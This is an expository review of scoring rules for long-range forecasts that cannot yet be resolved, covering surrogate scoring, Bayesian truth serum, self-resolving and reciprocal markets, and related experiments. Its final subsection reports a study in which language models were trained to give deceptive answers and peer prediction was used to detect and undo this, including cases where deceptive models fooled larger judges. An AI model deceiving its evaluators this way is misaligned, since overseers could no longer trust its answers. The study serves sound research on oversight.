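Another option is to score forecasts against a stand-in yes-or-no answer that is sometimes wrong, then correct for its errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, borrow the correction from methods for training machine learning models on mislabelled data.

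The stand-in has two error rates. Let $e_0$ be the probability that it says yes when the truth is no, and $e_1$ the probability that it says no when the truth is yes. Let $L_1$ be the loss that the organiser charges when the stand-in says yes, and $L_0$ the loss when it says no. The organiser wants the average charge to equal the true Brier score, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. That gives two equations:

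$$(1-e_1)L_1 + e_1L_0 = (1-p)^2,$$
$$e_0L_1 + (1-e_0)L_0 = p^2.$$

Solving them gives

$$L_1 = \frac{(1-e_0)(1-p)^2 - e_1p^2}{1-e_0-e_1}, \qquad L_0 = \frac{(1-e_1)p^2 - e_0(1-p)^2}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

Take a forecast of 0.8 with $e_0 = 0.1$ and $e_1 = 0.2$. The true Brier score would be 0.04 or 0.64. The corrected losses are

$$L_1 = \frac{0.9\times0.04-0.2\times0.64}{0.7} \approx -0.131, \qquad L_0 = \frac{0.8\times0.64-0.1\times0.04}{0.7} \approx 0.726.$$

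If the event will happen, the stand-in is yes 80% of the time, and the average loss is $0.8\times(-0.131)+0.2\times0.726 = 0.04$. If it won't, the average is $0.1\times(-0.131)+0.9\times0.726 = 0.64$. The loss of $-0.131$ is below zero, the lowest possible Brier score, because it offsets the loss of 0.726 that the forecaster gets when the stand-in is wrongly no.

Without the correction, forecasters could improve their expected scores by misreporting their beliefs. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely expects the stand-in to be yes with probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.1 = 0.66$, and would get the best expected score by reporting 0.66.

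The correction removes bias but adds noise. The gap between $L_1$ and $L_0$ is the ordinary gap of 0.6 divided by $1-e_0-e_1$. In the example it is 0.86, and for an event that will happen, the stand-in's errors give the loss a standard deviation of 0.34. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the gap is 6 and the standard deviation is 3. Reducing the standard error of a forecaster's average loss to 0.1 would then take about 900 questions instead of 12. If the error rates add up to exactly 1, the stand-in is as likely to be yes when the truth is no as when it is yes, so no correction can work.

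The calculation also assumes that the stand-in's errors are unrelated to the forecaster's. If the same misleading report causes both, the calculated average is wrong.

An organiser could estimate the error rates for a question about 2060 from old questions that have resolved. Nine of the 40 borders that Tetlock and colleagues asked about changed within 25 years, four of them in the first five. If the organiser had used "changed within five years" as a stand-in for "changed within 25", $e_0$ would have been zero and $e_1$ would have been 5/9, or 0.56. With only nine cases, the 95% confidence interval for $e_1$ runs from about 0.21 to 0.86, so the correction might need to multiply the gap between the two losses by as little as 1.3 or as much as 7. The organiser would also have to assume that borders will change after 2026 as they did after 1997.

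Liu and Chen propose getting the error rates from the forecasters themselves. Each person's stand-in is a report from a randomly chosen peer. If the peer reports a probability, the organiser draws a yes or no at random with that probability. The organiser then counts how often one, two and three random peers say yes to the same question. Let $P_1$ be the share of questions whose true answer is yes, and $P_0$ the rest. If peers' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, those three frequencies are

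$$c_1 = P_1(1-e_1)+P_0e_0,$$
$$c_2 = P_1(1-e_1)^2+P_0e_0^2,$$
$$c_3 = P_1(1-e_1)^3+P_0e_0^3.$$

Suppose 60% of the true answers are yes, with $e_1 = 0.2$ and $e_0 = 0.3$. A single peer says yes 60% of the time, two both say yes 42% of the time, and three all say yes 31.8% of the time. The organiser sees only these frequencies and works backwards to $e_1$ and $e_0$. The ratio $(c_3-c_1c_2)/(c_2-c_1^2)$ equals $(1-e_1)+e_0$, which is 1.1 here. This ratio and the equation for $c_1$ are enough to recover 0.2 and 0.3.

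The organiser needs to know only whether more than half of the answers are yes, not the exact share. Without knowing this, the organiser couldn't distinguish a group that always says the opposite of what it believes from an honest group facing the opposite questions. The organiser can fairly safely assume that most distant questions about dramatic events will resolve no.

The method also gives no reward for the simplest form of collusion, in which everyone always says yes. All three frequencies then equal 1, the estimated error rates add up to 1, and nobody receives a reward. Liu and Chen prove that, with enough questions and forecasters, honesty is the best strategy even when others are dishonest, provided that each person follows the same policy on every question. The method still requires errors to be independent, an assumption that is hard to defend for a set of questions about one shared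 future.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, needs no stand-in outcome at all. Respondents choose an answer from a list and also predict what share of the other respondents will choose each answer. A respondent who picks answer $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ earns, in the simplest version,

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

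Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers, which the organiser can check as soon as the survey closes. The term before the sum raises the score of people whose answer was more common than the group predicted.

This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose energy specialists know that either 40% or 10% of them privately expect fusion to supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2060, and consider both equally likely. A specialist who expects it should give the higher figure an 80% probability, and so predicts that 34% of colleagues agree. A specialist who doesn't expect it predicts 22%. The believer therefore thinks the group will underestimate how common the belief is. If everyone else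 is honest, the believer expects about 0.17 points from the first term for answering yes and −0.12 for answering no, despite expecting two-thirds of colleagues to disagree.

That is an advantage over paying for agreement, where a specialist with a minority view would hide it. The proof requires many respondents who start from the same prior beliefs and who treat their own opinion as evidence in this way. It also treats people with the same opinion as interchangeable, so a specialist who believes in fusion after years of study earns no more for the answer than one who guessed. The method rewards people for reporting their opinions honestly, but the group can still be wrong.

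MIT's page on the research programme, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists forecasts of political events among its applications. It also lists a 2017 paper in *Nature* by Prelec and two colleagues, who use the same information to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of respondents say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, and it is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The people who know this also know that many others will get it wrong. The method can overturn a majority, but only if some respondents know better, and it is hard to say who knows better about 2060.

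### Markets that close without an outcome

A prediction market combines forecasts as they arrive, whereas asking each person for a single answer leaves the organiser to combine the answers afterwards. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that never needs the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts, and make their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.

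If the market stood at $p_{t-1}$ before a forecaster moved it to $p_t$, and the last forecast is $r$, the forecaster earns

$$r\ln\frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

Someone who moves the market from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 0.061 if it closes at 0.70, and loses 0.061 if it closes at 0.40. Forecasters could still all be lazy and repeat the same number, but then nobody after the first would improve on an earlier forecast, and the payments would be zero.

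The argument for honest reporting is that the last forecaster knows everything the earlier ones revealed, and more. Rational people don't expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. A forecaster who honestly reports 60% therefore expects the last forecast to be 60% on average.

However, forecasters can try to mislead those who come after them. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market at 0.50 in which a forecaster receives weak evidence and believes the probability is 0.49. Others know that different evidence would have led this forecaster to believe 0.99. If the next forecaster knows almost nothing, a false report of 0.99 brings the next forecast to about 0.99 too, so the two agree and both look certain. When payment depends on the log score against that next forecast, the first forecaster earns −0.055 by lying and −0.693 by telling the truth.

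The remedy is distance. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, so that at least $k$ people with fresh evidence always separate a scored forecaster from the one who sets the final number. Their evidence gradually washes out the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a forecaster's true belief and the final forecast that the forecaster expects is at most

$$\frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k.$$

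In this bound, $\eta$ is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence, and $\delta$ measures how informative the evidence is. Suppose each person has a private yes-or-no clue that is right 80% of the time. Then $\eta = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.2$, and 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. If the clues are right 65% of the time, it takes 75 forecasters, and at 55% it takes 461. Clues about 2060 are probably closer to the weak end of this range, so a market on a question about that year might need hundreds of people who each know something new.

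Forecasters must also have different information. The proof assumes that everyone shares a common prior and that, given the outcome, one person's evidence provides no information about another's. Ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions to guarantee honest trading, but in those markets the actual outcome eventually corrects the price. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design on people, which they name as the most important next step.

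### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is easier to run. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong track records, split them into groups, and pay each person for predicting the median forecast of the other group. The researchers hope that forecasters who expect the other group to research a question carefully will conclude that the best way to predict that group's median is to do the same.

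They use a game to show what could go wrong. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. The game has three equilibria, where nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. In these, everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. The organiser wants everyone to say 500 million but can't demand it, because the organiser doesn't know that serious modelling gives that answer.

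Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game does. They also believe that anyone who does the work will reach the same number. They can now win only by matching Anna, and Karger and colleagues conclude that the careful answer, 500 million, is the only equilibrium left. That is slightly too strong by their own definition of equilibrium. If Bob and Charlie both say 100 million, neither can win by switching alone, because the other's answer still won't match Anna's. But Bob never wins less by saying 500 million than by giving another answer, and he may win more, so it is the sensible choice as long as the work takes him little effort.

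The bigger problem is that Anna's influence comes from a prize that requires everyone to match. In the format that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments, forecasters try to match the other group's median. If one member of a group of 25 says 500 million and the other 24 say 100 million, the median is 100 million, so the other group does best by saying 100 million too. This format supports the careful answer only if most members of each group are diligent and the other group believes they are.

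Karger and colleagues therefore rely on more than the payment rule. They suggest choosing people who care about their reputation, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges reward good written reasoning. Anonymous teams would make it harder for friends on opposite sides to agree on an answer in advance. A forecaster might also move an answer away from what they believe because the other group seems too optimistic. Karger and colleagues respond that superforecasters have been well calibrated, though mostly on short-range questions.

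### Effort and the flat prior

A second model explains why prizes might lead to more research. The truth is a number $\theta$, such as world population in 2060. A forecaster who puts in effort $e$ gets a private estimate $x$ that is right on average and has variance $1/e$. The forecaster then reports $f$, and ends up with

$$U = -\lambda(f-\theta)^2-\pi(f-\bar f)^2-C(e),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the other reports, $\lambda$ is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, $\pi$ is the size of the prize and $C(e)$ is the cost of the effort. (The model uses the average where the tournaments use the median.) The best report is a weighted average of two expectations:

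$$f = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid x]+\pi\,\mathbb{E}[\bar f\mid x]}{\lambda+\pi}.$$

Karger and colleagues assume a flat prior, under which every value of $\theta$ is equally plausible before the research starts. The forecaster then knows nothing except $x$, so the best guess of the truth is $x$. If the others honestly report their estimates, their average is $\theta$, and the best guess of that is also $x$, so the forecaster reports $x$ however large the prize is.

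The expected loss from an imprecise estimate is $(\lambda+\pi)/e$, so a bigger prize makes precision more valuable. If effort costs $c$ per unit, the best level of effort is $e = \sqrt{(\lambda+\pi)/c}$. Raising the prize from zero to three times $\lambda$ doubles the effort and halves the variance of each estimate.

No real forecaster of world population starts from a flat prior, because the United Nations publishes projections that everyone has seen. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) solve a game with the same kind of payoff, where people have both public and private information. They model it on Keynes's "beauty contest", in which people win by guessing what others will choose.

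Let $a$ be the precision of the public information (one divided by its variance) and $b$ the precision of each private estimate. Let $r = \pi/(\lambda+\pi)$ be the share of the payoff that depends on matching others. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the private estimate a weight of $b/(a+b)$. Now suppose everyone else gives theirs a weight of $\kappa$. The forecaster expects the average report to lie closer to the public figure than the truth does, and moves towards the public figure too. The weight that is consistent with everyone reasoning this way satisfies

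$$\kappa = \frac{b}{a+b}\,(1-r+r\kappa), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-r)b}{(1-r)b+a}.$$

If $a = 0$, there is no public information, $\kappa$ is 1, and forecasters report honestly, as in the result of Karger and colleagues. With $a = b = 1$, the weight is 0.5 when there is no prize. When the prize counts nine times as much as the truth, $r$ is 0.9 and the weight falls to $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09.

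Suppose the public projection for 2060 is 10 billion people and a forecaster's private research points to 9 billion. The honest forecast is 9.5 billion, but with $r = 0.9$ the forecaster reports 9.91 billion. Averaging the forecasts of a large group cancels out the private errors, but the average still contains 91% of the public projection's error, compared with half if everyone forecast honestly. The forecasts will also be close together, which an observer could easily mistake for well-founded confidence.

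Public information can reverse the conclusion about effort. In Morris and Shin's equilibrium, the value of removing one unit of variance from the forecaster's knowledge is $(\lambda+\pi)(1-r+r\kappa)^2$. With a flat prior this is $\lambda+\pi$, as before. With $a = b = 1$ and $r = 0.9$ it is $0.33\lambda$, two-thirds less than the $\lambda$ a forecaster would gain with no prize, because there is little point in learning something that nobody else will report. For small prizes, the formula implies that reciprocal scoring encourages research only if private information is more precise than public information. The model leaves out team discussion and reputation, so the two-thirds figure isn't a prediction about real tournaments.

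People can also choose which sources to study. Karger and colleagues adapt the framework of Myatt and Wallace (2012), who find in *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* that players attend to the clearest sources, even if those sources are inaccurate. A well-known projection with a single headline number is easier to coordinate on than a better but obscure technical study.

Karger and colleagues discuss private information, using the example of an article in an uncommon language that the other team probably hasn't read. They propose using teams so large that useful private information becomes rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use the article.

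This is a good reply for facts that a diligent team would find. When it works, private information becomes public, and the payment rule doesn't discourage anyone from using public information. But the calculation depends heavily on each person having a 10% chance of finding the article. If the chance is 1%, the whole team misses it 61% of the time. The finder also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. An unusual way of thinking about the next 30 years is harder to pass on than an article, and the forecasters with one have the most reason to keep it out of their answers.

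### Errors that everyone shares

Large teams can spread information, but they can't supply what no member knows. Suppose all forecasters but one rely on the same flawed model, which gives a 10% chance to each of a set of events whose true probability is 30%. The dissenter correctly says 30%. Scored against the others' median, the dissenter has a loss of 0.04 per question and everyone else has a loss of zero. Scored against the outcomes, the dissenter would have an average loss of 0.21 and the others 0.25. In a self-resolving market, a dissenter who moves the forecast from 10% to 30% loses 0.116 when later forecasters move it back.

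In another possible world, the true probability is 10%, and the forecasters use the same model and give the same answers. Any score that an organiser computes from the reports alone must be the same in both worlds, so the organiser can't use it to tell which world the forecasters are in. Adding forecasters who use the same model only makes the agreement look more impressive. Long-range questions are especially vulnerable to this problem because people who forecast 2060 rely on the same few projections and the same recent history, and there are no early outcomes to contradict them.

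Even a little copying among peers can distort the error rates that Liu and Chen's method estimates. In the earlier example, peers were wrong on 20% of the questions whose answer was yes and 30% of those whose answer was no, or 24% of all questions. If every peer instead copies a single source with those error rates, they all say yes on the same 60% of questions, whether the organiser compares one, two or three peers. The formulas then put both error rates at zero, so the organiser treats the source's answers as the truth even though about a quarter of them are wrong. If the peers copy that source on only one question in five and judge independently on the rest, the estimated error rates are 10% and 15%, half of their true values.

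## Experiments on reciprocal scoring and other peer scores

In theory, forecasters who are paid for matching skilled peers might report their honest beliefs, or they might converge on a figure that everyone has seen. Experiments are needed to show what they do in practice. Most of these experiments use questions that resolve quickly, so that researchers can check whether forecasters with high peer scores were accurate.

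### Reciprocal scoring on ten short questions

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate than scoring against the outcome does. Participants recruited online predicted ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away, including the price of oil, the highest temperature in Central Park and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, they gave five numbers that they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan. They excluded 195 people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave contradictory answers, which left 1,284.

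Each person was randomly assigned to one of three arms. In the Brier arm, 423 people competed for five $100 prizes by trying to get closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal arm, 428 people competed for the same prizes by trying to get closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The 433 people in the control arm entered a lottery for $100 prizes in which accuracy didn't matter. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

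Oil prices and case counts have different units, so the researchers put all errors on a common scale. They squared the distance between each forecast and the outcome, subtracted the control arm's average and divided by the control arm's standard deviation. Lower scores are better. A few very inaccurate forecasts raise the average, so the median person scores below zero even in the control arm.

| Arm | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, all five numbers | Median minutes spent |
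|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the middle forecast, which was the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier arms were almost equal (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control arm. The two scoring methods also did not differ significantly in an earlier, smaller pilot.

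This result doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The mean error was −0.18 in the Brier arm and −0.12 in the reciprocal arm. Calculated from the sample sizes and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the gap (reciprocal minus Brier) is about −0.07 to 0.19. That range includes both a slight advantage for reciprocal scoring and a disadvantage large enough to erase everything Brier scoring gained over the control arm.

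When Karger and colleagues used all five numbers, the reciprocal arm did slightly worse than the Brier arm (p = 0.03). This may be because its forecasters gave wider ranges, rather than because they were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The measure adds up the squared distance from each of the five numbers to the outcome, which penalises honest ranges. If someone's five numbers for a temperature are 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 degrees and the true figure is 75, the penalty is 500, whereas writing 75 five times would give a penalty of zero. Even before the outcome is known, forecasters can minimise their expected penalty by bunching all five numbers around a best guess. The typical range in the reciprocal arm was wider than in the Brier arm on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

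It is also hard to attribute the advantage over the control arm to the scoring rule alone, because the arms received different instructions. Control participants were asked to answer as they would if they were talking with friends, while everyone else read that the study was looking for new superforecasters. People in the reciprocal arm also read that the panel was known to be very accurate, and that the best way to win was therefore to be as accurate as possible, so they didn't have to work out the honest strategy for themselves.

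Forecasters in the reciprocal arm also don't seem to have had a separate idea of what the panel would say. For new cases in India, their median forecast was about 122,000, compared with 118,000 in the Brier arm, where people were trying to predict the true number. The superforecasters on the panel had a median of about 75,000. This is how reciprocal scoring should work when forecasters know only that their peers are good forecasters. The result doesn't show what happens when everyone has read the same United Nations projection for 2060 and expects the panel to start from it.

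The panel had also earned its reputation on short-range questions like these. Nobody has a comparable record on 30-year questions, so a participant in a tournament about 2050 has less reason to treat predicting the panel's forecast as equivalent to predicting the outcome. The experiment did not vary the panel's quality or reputation, so it can't show how much the result depends on either.

The scoring was also one-way. Participants tried to predict the panel, but the panel wasn't rewarded for predicting them. In a real reciprocal tournament, both groups could settle on an easy answer, a failure that can't occur in a one-way contest.

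### Ranking COVID-19 policies

Karger and colleagues' other study did score each team against the other's forecasts. In August 2020, they recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Each person forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, first under existing policy and then under each of 11 single policy changes and two bundles of changes. Forecasters earned more the closer they came to the other team's median. They had two weeks, working alone for the first four days and then sharing arguments within their team.

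Forecasters were asked to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that nothing else changed. Without that assumption, a forecaster who thought masks saved lives might still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when an epidemic is getting worse.

The median estimates across both teams gave the following ranking.

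| Policy | Estimated deaths avoided in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| School closures, vaccine prize and contact tracing together | 20,000 |
| Making masks and mailing them to everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
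| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The middle of the ranking depends on how each policy's effect is calculated. The mask mandate (30,000 fewer deaths) ranks ahead of the ban on gatherings of more than 10 people (23,900 fewer) if the group's median death toll under each policy is subtracted from its median baseline.

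The estimates are at least coherent. The forecasters estimated that the three policies in the top bundle would together avoid 48,000 deaths, fewer than the sum of their estimates for each policy alone (64,750). That makes sense, since masks prevent fewer infections when people are staying at home.

The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical orders). The correlation was 0.60 at the 25th percentile of their forecasts and 0.74 at the 75th. Karger and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the method produces stable estimates. The agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the prize rewarded people for agreeing and both teams could read the same epidemiological models.

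Only the study's forecasts of total deaths could be checked against actual outcomes, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000, between the group's 75th and 95th percentiles. For 2021, the median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but the country had already recorded nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. Other projections from the period were similarly low for 2020, as one would expect if everyone relied on the same information. The ranking could still be right, but one could not have told from the agreement between the teams that the totals were wrong.

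Nobody can observe what a federal mask mandate would have done in August 2020, so Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking of policies with later research on similar policies. Sharma and colleagues' 2021 analysis of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings fit the ranking. Other studies found only weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters ranked low. However, several studies also found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their study was considerably stricter than many of the rules and recommendations American authorities issued.

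That may be correct, but it shows how flexible this sort of check is. Researchers can count studies that agree as support for the ranking and attribute any disagreement to a difference in definitions. The check would be more convincing if the researchers had named the studies they would compare against, or at least the type of study, before seeing the results.

Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said that they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said that they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%. Seven of the 19 had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought that the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information that it lacked. The theory predicts these departures from honesty, and they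 occurred among people whom the organisers had chosen partly for caring about accuracy.

So the experiment that measured accuracy didn't reward groups for predicting each other's forecasts, and the tournament that did couldn't measure the accuracy of its main results. A test that combined the two would be simple to run. Two teams could predict each other's medians on questions that resolve within a year, while a comparison group was scored against the outcomes. The test would be more informative if some questions had a prominent published forecast that the organisers had reason to think was wrong. A tournament on existential risk later used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future, but most of its outcomes are still unknown.

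### Finding the best forecasters without outcomes

Even if peer scores don't make people more careful, they might identify good forecasters. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested this on 14 existing datasets with known outcomes. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from a later US government forecasting competition, and seven from the MIT experiments that the question about Philadelphia came from.

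Wang and colleagues calculated five peer scores for each person. Two were the proxy and surrogate scores from the theory, which are meant to estimate a person's true score. The other three reward people whose answers match those of a random peer more often than expected by chance. They then averaged the forecasts of the people with the best peer scores and compared the result with the outcomes. They selected 10% of the participants or ten people, whichever was more, so in the smallest datasets, with 20 people each, they averaged the forecasts of half the group.

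All five scores identified better-than-average forecasters. The top 5% by peer score had a true average Brier score of about 0.15, compared with about 0.225 for everyone. (Wang and colleagues use a doubled version of the Brier score, so these figures are half of theirs.) But the rankings were far from perfect. The five methods agreed on about half of the people whom each placed in the top 30%, and about 60% of those people belonged there, compared with the 30% expected from picking at random.

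Across all 14 datasets, averaging the selected people's forecasts gave a Brier score of about 0.11, compared with 0.145 for a simple average of everyone's forecasts. Wang and colleagues' choice of peer score made little difference. On one Good Judgment Project dataset, the selected group scored between 0.033 and 0.040, compared with 0.087 for the full group. In that dataset, choosing people by their peer scores worked as well as choosing them by their true scores.

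The gains mostly disappeared in the later government competition. In one of its datasets, the selected group did slightly worse than the full group. Participants answered about 28 to 37 questions each, compared with 40 to 62 in the Good Judgment Project, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this was too little data for the peer scores. A tournament on the distant future would therefore need to ask each person dozens of questions, and those questions would have to require similar skills.

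The methods did worse in one of the MIT datasets, where the majority was right on only 62% of questions. All five selected people whose average forecast scored between 0.26 and 0.27, which was worse than answering 50% to everything (0.25) or taking the simple average of everyone (0.24). In another MIT dataset the majority was right on only 58% of questions, but four of the five methods helped. Peer scores can therefore still work when the majority is often wrong, but an organiser without outcomes couldn't have known which of these two situations applied.

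In the seven forecasting tournament datasets, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, so a person who agreed with others was likely to be accurate. Nobody knows whether the majority is as reliable on questions about 2060. The tournaments also covered many separate events, so one mistaken assumption was unlikely to affect most of the answers. Wang and colleagues advise caution when forecasters discuss the questions first, or are machine predictors trained on similar data with similar methods.

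When there are no outcomes, researchers can still test whether people who predict their peers well hold different views from those who predict them badly. In a 2025 survey of experts on digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience), skill at predicting other respondents was largely unrelated to people's own beliefs, so giving skilled predictors more weight would have changed the group's answers little. This could mean that the group's view is robust, or that knowing what colleagues think is unrelated to knowing the future of digital minds, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

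### Replication Markets

The largest practical use of peer scoring was Replication Markets, which began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Volunteers estimated the chance that each of about 3,000 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study. Other teams planned to repeat only about 5% of the studies, so most of the questions would never resolve. Results for the rest would take around a year, which was too long to keep people interested.

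In the project described in *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), each monthly round began with a week of surveys. The organisers scored these with surrogate scoring rules, so they could award prizes straight away. Two weeks of trading in prediction markets followed, with payouts meant to depend on actual replications.

Most claims in the markets would never be resolved, so the organisers planned to choose claims for replication at random and scale up the payouts. If a claim has a 5% chance of being chosen, traders receive 20 times the normal payout if it is chosen and nothing if it isn't. Their expected payout is the same as if every claim were resolved, so they have a reason to research them all. Unlike a peer score, this method doesn't require an assumption about how forecasters' errors are related. But it can't be used for a set of questions about 2060, because none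 of them can be resolved early.

Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after they began awarding monthly prizes, and some winners mentioned their awards on personal websites. There was no comparison group, but this is still useful evidence because long-range tournaments have to keep people involved for years before scoring them on outcomes.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation between market prices and survey forecasts weighted toward people with good surrogate scores. They concede that without outcomes they can't say much about whether they found the real experts. Market prices are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for outcomes. In four earlier projects with known outcomes, prices correctly predicted the result for 73% of 104 studies.

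The project's opening round shows how little the correlation can settle. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, asked 226 people 12 questions about the replication rate: one about the overall rate, six about groups of disciplines and five about time periods. Survey forecasts weighted by surrogate scores had a correlation of 0.935 with the market prices, but the plain average of the survey answers had a correlation of 0.957, so the peer scores didn't bring the survey any closer to the market on these questions.

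Two sets of forecasts can also be highly correlated but far apart. Gordon and colleagues tried another way of weighting the surveys by surrogate score, and its correlation with market prices was even higher, at 0.963. The two methods ranked the fields in nearly the same order, but the weighted surveys gave an overall replication rate of 31%, compared with 47% for the market. For economics, the figures were 36% and 57%. Nearly two-thirds of the traders had also completed the survey, which closed the day before trading opened, so the two groups weren't independent.

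Replication Markets also doesn't test self-resolving markets, which pay according to their last forecast. Its traders expected their payouts to depend on actual replications. Even if an organiser later settles a market like this on its final price, the prices come from people who were trying to predict the replication results. Traders who know from the start that the final price alone will determine their payouts might behave quite differently.

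In the project's eighth round, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. It would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though the effects were smaller than the organisers had feared. Surrogate scoring gives no reward when everyone colludes on one answer, but a third of participants working together can evidently still profit.

### Peer prediction as a reward for language models

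Developers can generate as many forecasts as they want from language models, so a peer score could provide training feedback on distant questions before they resolve. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models, although not on forecasts.

Their reward measures how much one model's answer helps an evaluator predict another model's answer. The evaluator is a separate language model, often a much smaller one. It first estimates the probability that model B will give its answer $A_B$ to a question. It then reads model A's answer $A_A$ and estimates the probability again. Model A receives

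$$\ln \Pr(A_B \mid A_A) - \ln \Pr(A_B).$$

If A's answer raises the evaluator's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, A earns 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, A loses 0.69. Every model takes a turn in each role. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium if all the models and evaluators have the same prior beliefs, and an approximate equilibrium if their priors differ but the pool is large and diverse.

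The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the evaluator predict other answers, including other models' mistakes. A misleading answer makes the evaluator's predictions worse.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. To undo the damage, they generated new answers, scored them by peer prediction with a 135-million-parameter evaluator, and trained the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each. This restored most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers. The usual alternative, training on grades that a judge model gives each answer directly, worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

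Small evaluators also did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak evaluator relies heavily on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so the difference between a helpful answer and a misleading one is easier to see. The pattern held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, rather than one instructed to deceive.

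Peer prediction's advantage over the judge reverses when the evaluator is strong. Qiu and colleagues measured how well each score predicted whether an answer was correct, with participating models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With a 0.5-billion-parameter evaluator, the correlation was 0.19 for peer prediction and −0.02 for the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, it was 0.24 for the judge and −0.16 for peer prediction, meaning that peer prediction tended to give correct answers lower scores than incorrect ones. Choosing an evaluator therefore requires some questions with known answers, and Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several evaluators on them. For distant forecasts, the only such questions would be short-range or historical ones.

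Peer prediction can also fail when too many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller evaluator, although they were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

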